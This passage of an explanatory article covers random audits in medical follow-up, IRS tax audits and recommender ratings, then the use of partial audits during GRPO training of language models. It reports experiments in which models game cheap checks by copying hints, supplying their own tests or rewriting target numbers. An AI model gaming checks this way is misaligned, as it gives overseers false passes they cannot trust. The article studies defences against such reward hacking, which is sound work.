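In the last row, between 27 and 37 of the 100 sampled patients died. Each sampled patient represents four lost patients, which gives 108 to 148 deaths among the 400 lost patients. Adding the 12 known deaths brings the total to between 120 and 160.

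The width of the range is

W × u

where W is the share of all cases whose outcomes are missing at first, and u is the share of the followed-up cases whose outcomes are still missing at the end. The single calls leave three quarters of the lost patients unaccounted for, so the range is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 points. The intensive search leaves a tenth of its sample, and the range is 4 points. Sampling error comes on top of this and widens the last range to roughly 9% to 19%, because the clinic sampled only 100 people. Even so, it learns far more than it would from the calls, although it hears about fewer patients.

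Coppock and colleagues developed the method for randomised experiments, which compare two groups. The bounds pair the worst case for the treated group with the best case for the control group, and vice versa, so the widths of the two groups' ranges add up. The method makes no assumption about why people fail to answer, but if the intensive search also often fails, the bounds become too wide to be much use. In the Koffman survey, where u was 81%, they would rule out very little about the patients who had left.

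### Random and targeted tax audits

Taxpayers can't decline an audit as easily as patients can decline a telephone call. According to figures from 2018 and 2019, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selected about 15,000 returns a year for its random research audits. It drew them within groups defined by income and claimed credits, and examined them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it then put at $441 billion. It also uses them to train the score that helps select returns for targeted audits. It doesn't use the targeted audits to train the score or to estimate the part of the tax gap that comes from individuals misreporting their income.

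*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a collaboration between university researchers and the IRS, examined whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. The researchers ran simulations on data from research audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what auditing each return would find. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and received the results a year later. It then estimated the average unreported tax across all returns. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

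The purely revenue-seeking rule audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustments, meaning the extra tax an audit would find. Another rule chooses most of its audits this way but picks about 10% at random. Both estimate the average adjustment by applying a predictive model to all the returns. A third approach groups returns by predicted risk and draws at random within each group, with more audits in the riskier groups. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

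| How the 600 returns were chosen | How the average was estimated | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, some random | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Highest predictions, some random | Random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Random within risk groups | Weighting | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
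| Random within risk groups, tuned for precision | Weighting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | Random audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The table gives bias and spread as percentages of the true average. Weighted estimates and estimates from random audits alone are unbiased in theory, and their small biases in the table are probably due to chance.

Auditing some returns at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% but recovered $2.3 million (about 5%) less over the whole period. The confidence intervals for the amounts recovered overlap, so the true loss may be smaller or zero. Making every audit random would have lost 71% of the money.

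The weighted estimates were right on average, but the table shows that they missed by more in a typical run. The typical error, which combines bias and sampling variation, was about 10% for the rule with some random audits and a model, about 19% for the purely revenue-seeking rule, and 25% to 31% for the weighted estimates. The model could learn from earlier years. The weighting used only the current year's 600 audits, and a few returns with large adjustments can dominate a sample of that size.

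This does not make the biased estimate the safer choice, because a tax agency would not know the size of the bias. The researchers knew it was 6% because they had an audit result for every return. An augmented estimate might combine the advantages of both, but the paper leaves that to future research.

The test conditions also helped the revenue-seeking rule. The test began with two years of entirely random audits, and the tax returns available for audit changed every year, which kept exposing an imperfect model to new kinds of cases. The researchers caution that the rule may not explore enough in a larger population.

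Random audits fall more often on people who did nothing wrong, a burden that the dollar figures leave out. When every audit was random, 53% of them changed the tax bill by less than $200, compared with 37% under the revenue-seeking rule. Even line-by-line audits may miss sophisticated evasion by people with high incomes, and the IRS adjusts its estimates for misreporting that audits fail to find.

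### Ratings of songs that users did not choose

Users of music and film services mostly rate things they chose themselves, and they tend to choose things they expect to like. To study this effect, researchers at Yahoo collected about 300,000 ratings that users of Yahoo's music service gave to songs they chose, and another 54,000 from 5,400 users who each rated ten songs picked at random.

Tobias Schnabel, Adith Swaminathan and colleagues used this dataset in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which popularized inverse-probability weighting in recommendation research. They trained a standard rating-prediction model on the self-chosen songs, once without weights and once with them, and tested both versions on the randomly assigned songs. On a five-star scale, the average error was 1.15 stars without weights and 0.81 with them.

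Nobody at Yahoo had set the chance that a user would rate a given song, so Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate it. They used Bayes' rule:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The self-chosen ratings supply the two terms in the numerator. The denominator is the share of all songs, rated or not, that users would give r stars. It is unknown without random ratings, so the researchers estimated it from about 5% of the random ratings they had. Suppose users rate 2% of all songs, and five-star ratings make up 30% of the ratings they volunteer but 5% of the random ones. The chance that a user rates a five-star song is then 0.30 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 12%. If one-star ratings make up 25% of the volunteered ratings and 50% of the random ones, the chance for a one-star song is 1%.

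The researchers had no such help in a second test. They asked 290 people online to rate 24 coats of their own choice and 16 random ones, and estimated the probabilities from recorded features of the people and the coats. The average error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. Later work gives reason to suspect that the method of estimation limited the gain, though the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Asymmetric Tri-Training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Yuta Saito, 2020) points out that the results of such corrections often depend on which model estimates the probabilities. *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the corrected results stay biased if something unrecorded affects both what people choose to rate and how they rate it.

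Estimated probabilities are not always a problem. In simulations, Qian and colleagues deliberately left every relevant variable out of their model of who gets traced, and the mortality estimates barely changed. But the true chances of being traced mostly lay between 50% and 80%, which limited how far off the model could be, and the method also used a survival model that could correct for errors in the tracing model. The chances vary much more in the song example, where they differ by a factor of twelve.

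The Yahoo data covers randomly chosen songs, but its 5,400 users were not a random sample because they had agreed to take part in a survey. The test shows how well a model predicts what those users think of songs they didn't choose, and people who ignore surveys may have different tastes.

### Auditing stored episodes

A developer who keeps complete logs is in a better position than a clinic, because she can draw 500 episodes at random and have reviewers open all of them. The medical teams learned the outcomes of between 14% and 24% of the people they had lost to follow-up. Most of the doubt about their corrected figures comes from the people whose outcomes they didn't learn, and the developer can largely avoid that doubt.

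She also has no reason to restrict audits to recent episodes, because those from a year ago are as easy to open as yesterday's. And she can send some audited episodes to a second reviewer to get an idea of how often reviewers disagree, whereas a tax agency can hardly examine the same family twice for that purpose.

A log doesn't always contain the outcome. A reviewer can rerun an agent's code if the developer saved the files and settings it worked with, but can't tell from a transcript whether a hotel suited the traveller or whether medical advice helped. Somebody has to ask the user, who may not reply, so a small random sample with persistent follow-up is probably more useful than a brief survey sent to everybody.

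Some logs will also be missing. Users delete conversations, and some business customers don't let the developer keep any. If 5% of the episodes in a random draw are missing, the worst-case range for the failure rate is 5 percentage points wide, which is a lot when the true rate is 10%. People may be more likely to delete conversations about sensitive subjects, where failures could be more common or more harmful, so assuming that the deleted episodes resemble the others would be risky.

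The quality of an AI system's work is also harder to judge than whether a patient found by a clinic is alive, since two competent engineers may disagree about whether a piece of code is acceptable. In this respect an audit of an AI system is more like a tax audit, where examiners may be least able to recognise the worst cases.

The tax simulation used returns that people had already filed, so nobody could respond to the new audit rules by cheating differently. But when an AI system learns from its audits, each round of training changes which failures occur and how visible they are, so an estimate from last month's episodes may no longer describe the current system.

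## How audit results enter language-model training

When an audit exposes an accepted error during training, the developer has to use that finding to update the model's parameters. To estimate an average, she only had to weight each audited case by one over its audit probability. The same weight can work in training, but a common step in the training program undoes it.

### Judging each answer against its group

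In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a cheap check gives each answer a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. One popular way to do this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers (64 in that paper), and the program compares each answer with the rest of its group. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

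Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. The program then moves the parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to prompt x, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. Training pushes the model towards answers with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one.

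Older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO avoids this by comparing each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, though it often needs far more answers per prompt. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

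Some versions of GRPO only centre the rewards, which means they subtract the group average without dividing by s. Dividing by s, called normalisation, gives more influence to groups whose rewards are nearly all alike. Whether to normalise matters a great deal when audits are used.

Li and colleagues work through an example based on their arithmetic puzzles. An answer earns 1.2 if it passes the supplied test and 0.2 if it is well formed but fails. If the model writes four wrong answers that pass and four well-formed answers that fail, the average reward is 0.7, so centring gives each passing answer an advantage of +0.5 and each failing answer −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.53 changes these advantages to +0.94 and −0.94. Training makes the wrong answers that passed more likely with or without this normalisation.

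Li and colleagues summarise the effect on a group by adding up the advantages of the accepted errors and dividing by the number of answers. I'll call the result the push on the errors. Here it is +0.25 with centring alone and +0.468 with normalisation. It only roughly predicts how the error rate will change, because the change also depends on the directions in which the answers move the parameters.

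### What a caught error should earn

Suppose for now that the developer can audit every accepted answer. She still has to choose the reward c for a caught error. If she sets c to 0.2, the same as for any other failure, all eight answers in the example earn 0.2 and every advantage is zero. Training then no longer reinforces the errors, but it doesn't discourage them either.

Li and colleagues instead set c as far below the reward for failure as the reward for passing is above it. With a for the reward of an accepted answer and b for that of a rejected one,

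c = 2b − a = 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8

The errors now have the lowest reward in the group. Their advantages change from 0.5 to −0.5 with centring and from 0.94 to −0.94 with normalisation, and the push on them becomes −0.25 and −0.468 respectively.

A milder discount can fail completely. A caught error that receives a reward of 0.7 still receives more than an ordinary failure, so training still reinforces it. With normalisation, the discount has practically no effect in this group, because dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores the advantages to their old size. No value of c helps when all eight answers are accepted errors, because a full audit gives them all the same reward.

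### Reweighting the reward

Now suppose the developer can afford to audit each accepted answer only with probability p. An accepted answer keeps its reward a if she doesn't audit it or if the audit finds it correct. If the audit finds an error, the answer earns

a + (c − a)/p

The expected reward of an accepted error is then

(1 − p) × a + p × [a + (c − a)/p] = a + (c − a) = c

which is what it would earn under a full audit. This is the augmented estimate again. The cheap check's reward a is the prediction, and the audit supplies a correction weighted by 1/p.

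In Li and colleagues' example, p = 0.28, so a caught error earns 1.2 − 2.0/0.28 = −5.94. The penalty is this large because it also has to make up for the 72% of errors that go uncaught and earn 1.2 each.

If she gave caught errors −0.8 without reweighting, an accepted error would earn 1.2 − 0.28 × 2.0 = 0.64 on average. An honest failure earns 0.2, so in a group of errors and failures, centred training would still favour the errors. She would have to audit more than half of the accepted answers for training to discourage the errors on average.

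An unbiased reward is not enough by itself, because GRPO trains on advantages. With centring alone, the advantage of answer i in a group of K answers is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/K) × Σ rⱼ

This only adds and subtracts rewards, so its average over all possible audit draws is

E(Aᵢ) = E(rᵢ) − (1/K) × Σ E(rⱼ)

Every expected reward on the right equals the reward under a full audit, so every expected advantage also equals its value under a full audit. The update multiplies each advantage by ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), which depends on the model and the answer but not on who was audited, so the expected update is the same too. Li and colleagues prove this as their first lemma.

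The audits needn't be independent, just as they needn't be when estimating an average. The developer can audit whole groups of answers together, and if each answer keeps the same audit probability and the same correction, only the noise changes.

The guarantee covers the raw update from one batch of answers. Most training programs then clip large updates, and optimisers such as Adam rescale them according to the size of recent ones. After either step, the average change in the parameters can differ from what a full audit would produce. The model also generates its next answers after a noisy update instead of an average one, so two runs that start with the same expected update can still produce different models.

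### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks the correction

A large correction to one answer raises the standard deviation of its group. If the program then divides by that standard deviation, it cancels much of the correction. When the audit misses every error, the standard deviation stays small and training reinforces the errors at full strength.

In the example, the audits can catch from zero to four errors. The table gives the chance of each result when p = 0.28, along with the resulting push on the errors.

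| Errors caught | Chance | Push, centring alone | Push, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

With centring, the average push is −0.25, exactly what a full audit would give. With normalisation, a full audit would give −0.468 and no audit would give +0.468, but reweighted audits average +0.016. The developer has paid for 28% of the labels and used an unbiased reward, yet the average push is almost zero.

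In the row with one caught error, that error has a reward of −5.94 and a normalised advantage of −2.42. The other three errors each get +0.59, more than the +0.17 that the honest failures get. The caught error lowers the group average so far that the uncaught errors are above it. The uncaught errors also get a positive advantage with centring, +1.39, but there the caught error gets −5.75, enough to outweigh them.

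A bigger penalty wouldn't help much. In a group of K answers, a normalised advantage can never fall below

−(K − 1)/√K

which is −2.47 for eight answers, and the caught error is already close to that limit. As p shrinks, audits catch fewer errors while the effect of each catch stays bounded, so the average push goes back to its unaudited value of +0.468.

Even with normalisation, reweighting can still give errors an expected advantage of the correct sign if audits are frequent. Li and colleagues describe a group of two answers, one error and one failure. When c is below the failure reward, the error's expected advantage is (1 − 2p)/√2, which is negative once the audit probability p exceeds one half. But a developer who can audit more than half of her accepted answers has less need of the correction.

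The simplest remedy is to drop the division and only centre the rewards. This changes how much the model learns from easy and hard prompts, and it does not reduce the noise from the large weights.

### Correcting the whole group's advantages

A developer who wants to keep the normalisation can reweight after the division instead of before it. Li and colleagues credit this approach to a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), who developed it for coding agents. The developer audits either all of a group's accepted answers or none of them. If she audits the group, she calculates its normalised advantages twice, once from the cheap check's rewards and once from the audited ones. Each answer then gets

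Âᵢ = Aᵢ(cheap) + (Z/q) × [Aᵢ(audited) − Aᵢ(cheap)]

where q is the probability of auditing the group and Z is 1 if she audits it and 0 otherwise. Z/q averages one, so Âᵢ averages Aᵢ(audited), the advantage under a full audit. The division by the standard deviation can't spoil this because it takes place inside each set of advantages, before the random weight comes in.

In the example, an error's normalised advantage is +0.94 under the cheap check and −0.94 after an audit, a change of −1.87. With q = 0.28, the developer doesn't audit the group 72% of the time, and the error keeps its +0.94. The other 28% of the time, she audits the group and divides the change by q, which gives the error 0.94 − 1.87/0.28 = −5.75. The average is −0.94, and the average push on the errors is −0.468, the same as under a full audit. If she audited the group equally often but didn't divide the change by q, the average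 push would be +0.206.

She must also turn off any further division by the standard deviation in the training program, because normalising the corrected advantages again would bring back the bias.

The variance of each corrected advantage is

((1 − q)/q) × [Aᵢ(audited) − Aᵢ(cheap)]²

The first factor, which also appears in the variance of a weighted average, is 2.6 for q = 0.28 and 9 for q = 0.1. In the example, q is 0.28 and the squared change is 3.5, which gives a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, more than three times the size of the advantage the developer is trying to estimate. She needs many groups and many updates to average out this noise.

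Auditing whole groups also means she catches all four errors or none. With centring alone, both designs give an average push of −0.25 for the same expected number of labels, but the standard deviation of the push is 0.8 with whole-group audits and 0.4 with separate ones. Separate audits have a different kind of noise, because they push the model away from one error and towards a nearly identical one next to it purely because of which was drawn.

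Some groups are worth auditing more often than others. The square-root rule for estimates applies here too, so a group's audit probability q should be proportional to the typical size of the change in the advantages divided by the square root of the number of accepted answers she has to pay to audit. It is less clear which groups should be audited more often. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and his co-authors favour groups with many accepted answers. When Li and colleagues set the probabilities to reduce the variance on about 1,000 of their own groups, they gave lower probabilities to groups with many accepted answers.

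This method needs groups, and some developers have stopped using them for long agent runs. *GRPO without the maths* (2026) quotes the company z.ai on why it did so when training its model GLM-5.2. Splitting very long runs into pieces left attempts at the same prompt with different numbers of pieces, so z.ai switched to a method that learns from individual runs and uses a second model, a critic, to judge them. The reweighted reward should still be unbiased there if the program only subtracts the critic's prediction, because the advantage is still a simple sum of rewards and fixed numbers. If the program also rescales the advantages across a batch, the developer faces the same problem as before.

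### A separate correction for accepted errors

Moya and colleagues leave the cheap check's reward alone and use the audits to build a second push. Their method, projected audit correction, starts from the probability that the model produces an accepted error, p_H. The gradient of p_H is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make accepted errors more common as fast as possible. It equals the average, over the answers the model writes, of

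H × ∇ log π(y | x)

where H is 1 for an accepted error and 0 for any other answer. To estimate it, the developer adds up ∇ log π(y | x) for the errors her audits found, divides each term by that answer's audit probability, and divides the total by the number of answers generated. The estimate is unbiased as long as every accepted answer has a known, positive chance of an audit and the audits are accurate.

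She could subtract a multiple λ of this gradient from the ordinary update. However, correct answers and accepted errors often have a lot in common, such as the format that the check tests for, so moving the model away from the errors can also move it away from correct answers.

To avoid this, Moya and colleagues remove the part of the correction that lies along the gradient of the acceptance rate. The rest has no immediate effect on how fast acceptance rises. They assume that the check never rejects a correct answer, so the acceptance rate is the sum of the rate of correct answers and the rate of accepted errors. A correction that lowers one of these rates without changing the sum must raise the other by the same amount.

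A model with two parameters illustrates the difference between the plain and projected corrections. Suppose the gradient of the acceptance rate is (3, 0) and the gradient of the accepted-error rate is (1, 1). The gradient for correct answers is the first minus the second, or (2, −1). Ordinary training moves the parameters along (3, 0), which raises the accepted-error rate by 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3 units and the rate of correct answers by 6. The plain correction subtracts a multiple of (1, 1), while the projected correction first removes the part along (3, 0) and so subtracts a multiple of (0, 1).

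| Update | Accepted errors | Correct answers | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Plain correction, λ = 2 | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Projected correction, λ = 4 | −1 | +10 | +9 |

Both corrections reduce the errors by one unit, but the plain correction also slows the growth in correct answers, while the projected one speeds it up. The projected correction needs a larger λ because the projection leaves a smaller gradient, and if λ were below 3, the errors would still increase. If the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, the projection would leave nothing and the method would have no effect.

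In general, with g for the gradient of acceptance, h for the gradient of p_H, and h⊥ for the part of h at right angles to g, the accepted-error rate changes at the rate

h · g − λ × |h⊥|²

The first term is how much the low-effort check's rewards increase errors, and the second is how much the correction reduces them. Errors become less common when the second term is larger than the first.

Moya and colleagues also prove a bound for a whole stretch of training. Let q now be the share of accepted answers that are errors. Then at time t,

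q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors, and κ measures how strongly the projected correction acts on them. If D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the bound falls towards 10%. Doubling λ halves that figure to 5%.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The audits must cover every accepted error the model could produce, and κ must stay above zero as the model changes. The updates must follow exact gradients in tiny steps, whereas real training estimates both gradients from a limited number of answers. Moya and colleagues accept that partial audits can be enough if the direction they give stays close to the true one, but they treat this as something to check in practice. An unbiased estimate of h can still point the wrong way in any one batch, especially if the weights are large. If the estimate of g is wrong, the correction no longer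 leaves acceptance unchanged.

If the check rejects some correct answers, contrary to the assumption, training could make those answers rarer without changing the acceptance rate. Fewer answers could then be correct overall, even as accepted errors decline.

In their language-model version, Moya and colleagues rescale the correction to match the size of the optimiser's step. They use a single audit probability for all accepted answers, so dividing by it lengthens the estimated gradient without changing its direction, and the rescaling then cancels the weight. The direction may still be useful, but the expected correction no longer equals the one a full audit would give. Normalisation in GRPO can undo the weighting in the same way, because it also sets the size of the update after the weights are applied.

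### Using audits only to measure the check's error rates

A cheaper idea is to use a small set of audits to learn how often the check is wrong, and then adjust all the rewards accordingly. Moya and colleagues cite Cai and co-authors (2025) for corrections of this kind. Let α be the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer and β the chance that it rejects a right one. If the check returns a reward r of 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

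(r − α) / (1 − α − β)

A right answer earns r = 1 with probability 1 − β, so its corrected reward averages (1 − β − α)/(1 − α − β) = 1. A wrong answer earns r = 1 with probability α, so its corrected reward averages zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, calls this a backward correction and notes that it becomes noisy when 1 − α − β is small. When α and β are both 40%, for instance, the correction multiplies every reward difference by five.

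*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) needs few labels because it estimates only one pair of error rates for all prompts. It estimates them from a small calibration set, then trains on automatic scores alone. Its analysis assumes the automatic check's mistakes are random flips, so every wrong answer to a given prompt has the same chance of passing.

Accepted errors often don't behave like that. In the running example, the tests catch all 600 visible failures and none of the 400 hidden ones, so the overall rate α is 40%, and β is zero. The corrected reward is 1 for an accepted answer and −0.67 for a rejected one. It averages zero over all 1,000 failures, as intended. But every hidden failure still receives 1, the same as a correct answer, so training keeps reinforcing it.

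A correction that depends only on the verdict can't do better, because it gives every accepted answer the same reward. In GRPO, correcting with a single pair of rates changes even less. Subtracting the group average removes α, and the correction's denominator multiplies all the advantages by the same number, much like a higher learning rate. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, that multiplier cancels too. An audit with probability p instead gives each hidden failure an expected reward of c, no matter how reliably it passes the tests.

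Error rates differ widely in practice. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests for code rejected 82% to 91% of wrong answers, constraint checks on logic puzzles rejected 35% to 56%, and a language model judging answers to olympiad problems rejected only 9% to 13%. A developer who trained on all three kinds of task with one pooled rate would have the wrong rate for each. She could measure a separate rate for each task, but that wouldn't separate the visible failures from the hidden ones within a task.

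The rates also go out of date as the model learns. If training cuts the visible failures from 600 to 300 and leaves the 400 hidden ones, the same tests accept 57% of failures instead of 40%.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes a forward correction, which needs only β. The developer can estimate β during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. This can help when a check is too strict, for example when it rejects correct answers because of their format. It provides no information about accepted errors, because only rejected answers are rechecked. The review reports that the forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own errors, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. It adds that nobody has tested either correction against a false acceptance that a model can learn to exploit.

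Where mistakes are close to random, such as when a grading server occasionally returns the wrong verdict, estimating their rates is probably the better use of a small budget, because it avoids the very large weights that make individual audits so noisy. But the developer has to know that the mistakes are random. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) compares two similar options for measuring how well agents perform, random human audits and a statistical correction that combines three automatic judges and needs no human labels. It recommends the audits as the default whenever there is a budget for them, because their validity depends on random selection that the evaluator controls, while the correction depends on a model of how the judges err.

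## Training experiments with partial audits

Three studies from September and October 2026 trained language models while auditing only some of their answers. Moya and colleagues used a digit puzzle, and Li and colleagues used two coding tasks. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer general requests, with a reward model as the routine check.

| | Moya and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
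|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 3 and 4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Cheap check | Last two digits of the answer | Tests the model can tamper with | Small reward model |
| Audit | Whole answer | Real tests, or a check of the arithmetic | Two larger reward models |
| Share audited | 25% to 100% of accepted answers | 10% to 100% of accepted answers | 2% to 100% of all answers |
| Answers per training run | 320 | About 10,000 | About 307,000 |
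| Runs per design | 5 | 1 to 3 | 2 or 3 |

Runs of the same design differ only in their random numbers, and researchers call each run a seed. All the audits were automatic, so the researchers could check answers for their own records without passing the results to the training program.

### A quarter of the labels

In the digit puzzle, each prompt gives a rule for replacing every 1 or 2 with a pair of digits, followed by six digits to convert. A correct answer has twelve digits, but the quick check covers only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the last two digits right and at least one earlier digit wrong. A model that copies the hint passes the check without solving the puzzle.

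Moya and colleagues first trained the model Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with eight answers to each of two prompts. These are the average results on new puzzles:

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
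| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Plain correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain correction | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Plain correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Without audits, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the model almost stopped solving puzzles. A developer who saw only the check's verdicts would have thought training had gone very well. With a quarter of the accepted answers audited, the projected correction needed 72 audits per run instead of 293, and correctness rose in all five seeds.

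The projection, which removes the part of the correction that would slow the growth in acceptance, sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it. By the end, correctness was slightly higher without the projection at every audit rate, but the differences were no larger than the normal variation between seeds.

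This is an easy case for partial audits. Moya and colleagues designed the puzzle around one shortcut, so the model learns something about all copied hints when one is caught. The shortcut was also common. About 6 of the first 16 answers would be accepted errors, and a 25% audit should catch one or two of them.

The results also can't show whether reweighting helps, because rescaling the correction to the optimiser's step cancelled the weights. The lottery did give every accepted answer a chance of being audited. In a separate simulation with a very small neural network, Moya and colleagues instead audited a fixed set of answers and never checked the others. When that set was small, accepted errors were still common at the end of training.

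### Random audits with a fixed penalty

Li and colleagues gave their models more room to cheat. In LeetCode, a set of programming problems, the 4B model could supply its own test function, and an audit ran the problem's real tests. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, the 3B model could rewrite the target number, and an audit compared its expression with the original puzzle. In every run, about a quarter of the starting model's answers were accepted errors, and training lasted 40 steps of 256 answers each. I'll call the share of answers in the last ten steps that were accepted errors the late error rate.

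The most obvious design audits some accepted answers at random and gives each caught error a fixed penalty. In LeetCode a pass earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught error −2.5. Li and colleagues compared several ways of spending an audit budget of 33% of the accepted answers:

| Choice of audits in LeetCode | Late error rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 53% | 1 |
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% | 3 |
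| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% | 3 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0% to 0.2% | 3 |

Random audits with this penalty barely helped. An accepted error still earned 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. The program also normalised the advantages, so average rewards are only a rough guide. In one Countdown-Code run, randomly auditing whole groups at a 28% rate still left an error rate of 50% late in training.

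The late error rate understates how often the LeetCode models defined their own tests. With random group audits, 84% to 95% of late answers did so, including many that also solved the problem. On new problems, about half to three fifths of the answers were accepted errors, up from 15% before these runs.

The "fewest passes" rule has the same penalty and audit rate. It sorts the groups in a batch by how many answers passed the check, fewest first, then audits all the accepted answers group by group until the budget runs out. This works because an error gains most when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16 where every pass is an error and the other answers earn 0.5, a single error has a normalised advantage of 3.75, while 12 errors have only 0.56 each. Auditing the single error therefore removes a much larger advantage than auditing one of the 12.

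Audits chosen by the rule were also more likely to find errors. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of them found one, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups. As errors disappeared, fewer answers were accepted, so the audit budget, which was a share of accepted answers, shrank. Over a full run, the rule required about 1,350 audits, while auditing random groups required about 2,600.

Even full auditing can fail if the penalty is too mild. Li and colleagues audited every accepted answer in three LeetCode seeds but gave caught errors a reward of 0.5, the same as honest failures. The late error rates were 21%, 1% and 8%. When caught errors received −2.5 instead, the rates were zero in all three seeds.

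### What reweighting gained and lost

Reweighting allows a low audit rate to produce a strong enough average penalty. Li and colleagues tested both corrections that aim at the full-audit update, the reweighted reward and the group-level correction of the advantages. They ran each with three seeds in Countdown-Code, auditing 28% of accepted answers on average:

| Design in Countdown-Code | Late error rate | Accuracy on new puzzles, compared with "fewest passes" |
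|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | Under 1% | |
| Reweighted reward | Under 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Group-level correction | 0.4% to 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Full audit | Under 2% | From 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher |

Reweighting suppressed the errors. In LeetCode, the group-level correction also worked in two of three seeds, with late error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, but the rate in the third was 3.4%. The runs with reweighted rewards centred the advantages but did not normalise them. In one seed, adding normalisation raised the late error rate from 0.8% to 19%.

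In two of the Countdown-Code seeds, the model trained with reweighted rewards solved only about 41% and 45% of new puzzles, compared with 52% under the "fewest passes" rule. The group-level correction did not reduce accuracy on LeetCode, but that task was a poor test because accuracy there hardly changed even when accepted errors were widespread.

Answer length explains little of the gap. Some models had learned to write so much that they hit the length limit before finishing. Li and colleagues let the unfinished answers from the "fewest passes" and reweighted-reward models run to twice the limit, and only 9 of 1,779 were correct.

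A more serious possibility was that the full-audit update itself lowers accuracy. Both corrections are supposed to match that update on average, so they would have the same fault. Li and colleagues tested this by auditing every accepted answer in three more runs. For each seed, accuracy was within about two points of that under the "fewest passes" rule, so targeting the full-audit update can't explain a loss of 8 to 12 points.

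That leaves how the partial audits approximate the target. With a 28% audit probability, the group-level correction covers about 9 of the 32 groups in a batch and multiplies the changes to their advantages by 3.6. The other 23 groups keep the cheap check's advantages, including any that favour errors. The overcorrection in the audited groups and the missing correction in the others cancel on average, but not within a single update.

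Li and colleagues then kept the same target and expected budget but switched to the variance-reducing audit probabilities mentioned earlier, which are lower for groups with many accepted answers. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities and 1.2 points below the "fewest passes" rule. This strongly suggests that noise and allocation caused most of the loss, but the experiment used only one seed, and they haven't identified which part of the noise lowers accuracy.

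The improvement also required more checks than a full audit of the run, which used 5,089. Choosing the audit probabilities first required checking 5,250 accepted answers, in addition to the 1,498 audits used in training.

The evidence is a little less direct for the reweighted reward. It is meant to match a full audit with centred advantages, while the group-level correction is meant to match one with normalised advantages. Removing normalisation probably isn't what hurt the reweighted reward, though, because the "fewest passes" rule became about two points more accurate without normalisation in both seeds tested.

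The "fewest passes" rule is biased. In any one batch, groups with many passes usually have no chance of an audit, so the developer can't use the audit labels to estimate the overall error rate. The rule's average update also differs from the full-audit update. In Countdown-Code, this bias seems to have done less harm than the noise of unbiased corrections, and the rule needed only 28% as many labels as a full audit.

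Li and colleagues also tried the projected correction from the digit puzzle. The original version ruined the 3B model in one step, so they adapted the projection to the optimiser. With the adapted version, accepted errors rose to 65% by the end of the run, compared with 15% for the same correction without the projection. This result comes from one seed of a modified method, and it doesn't contradict the digit experiment, in which Moya and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. But it shows that success on the puzzle doesn't guarantee success in other settings.

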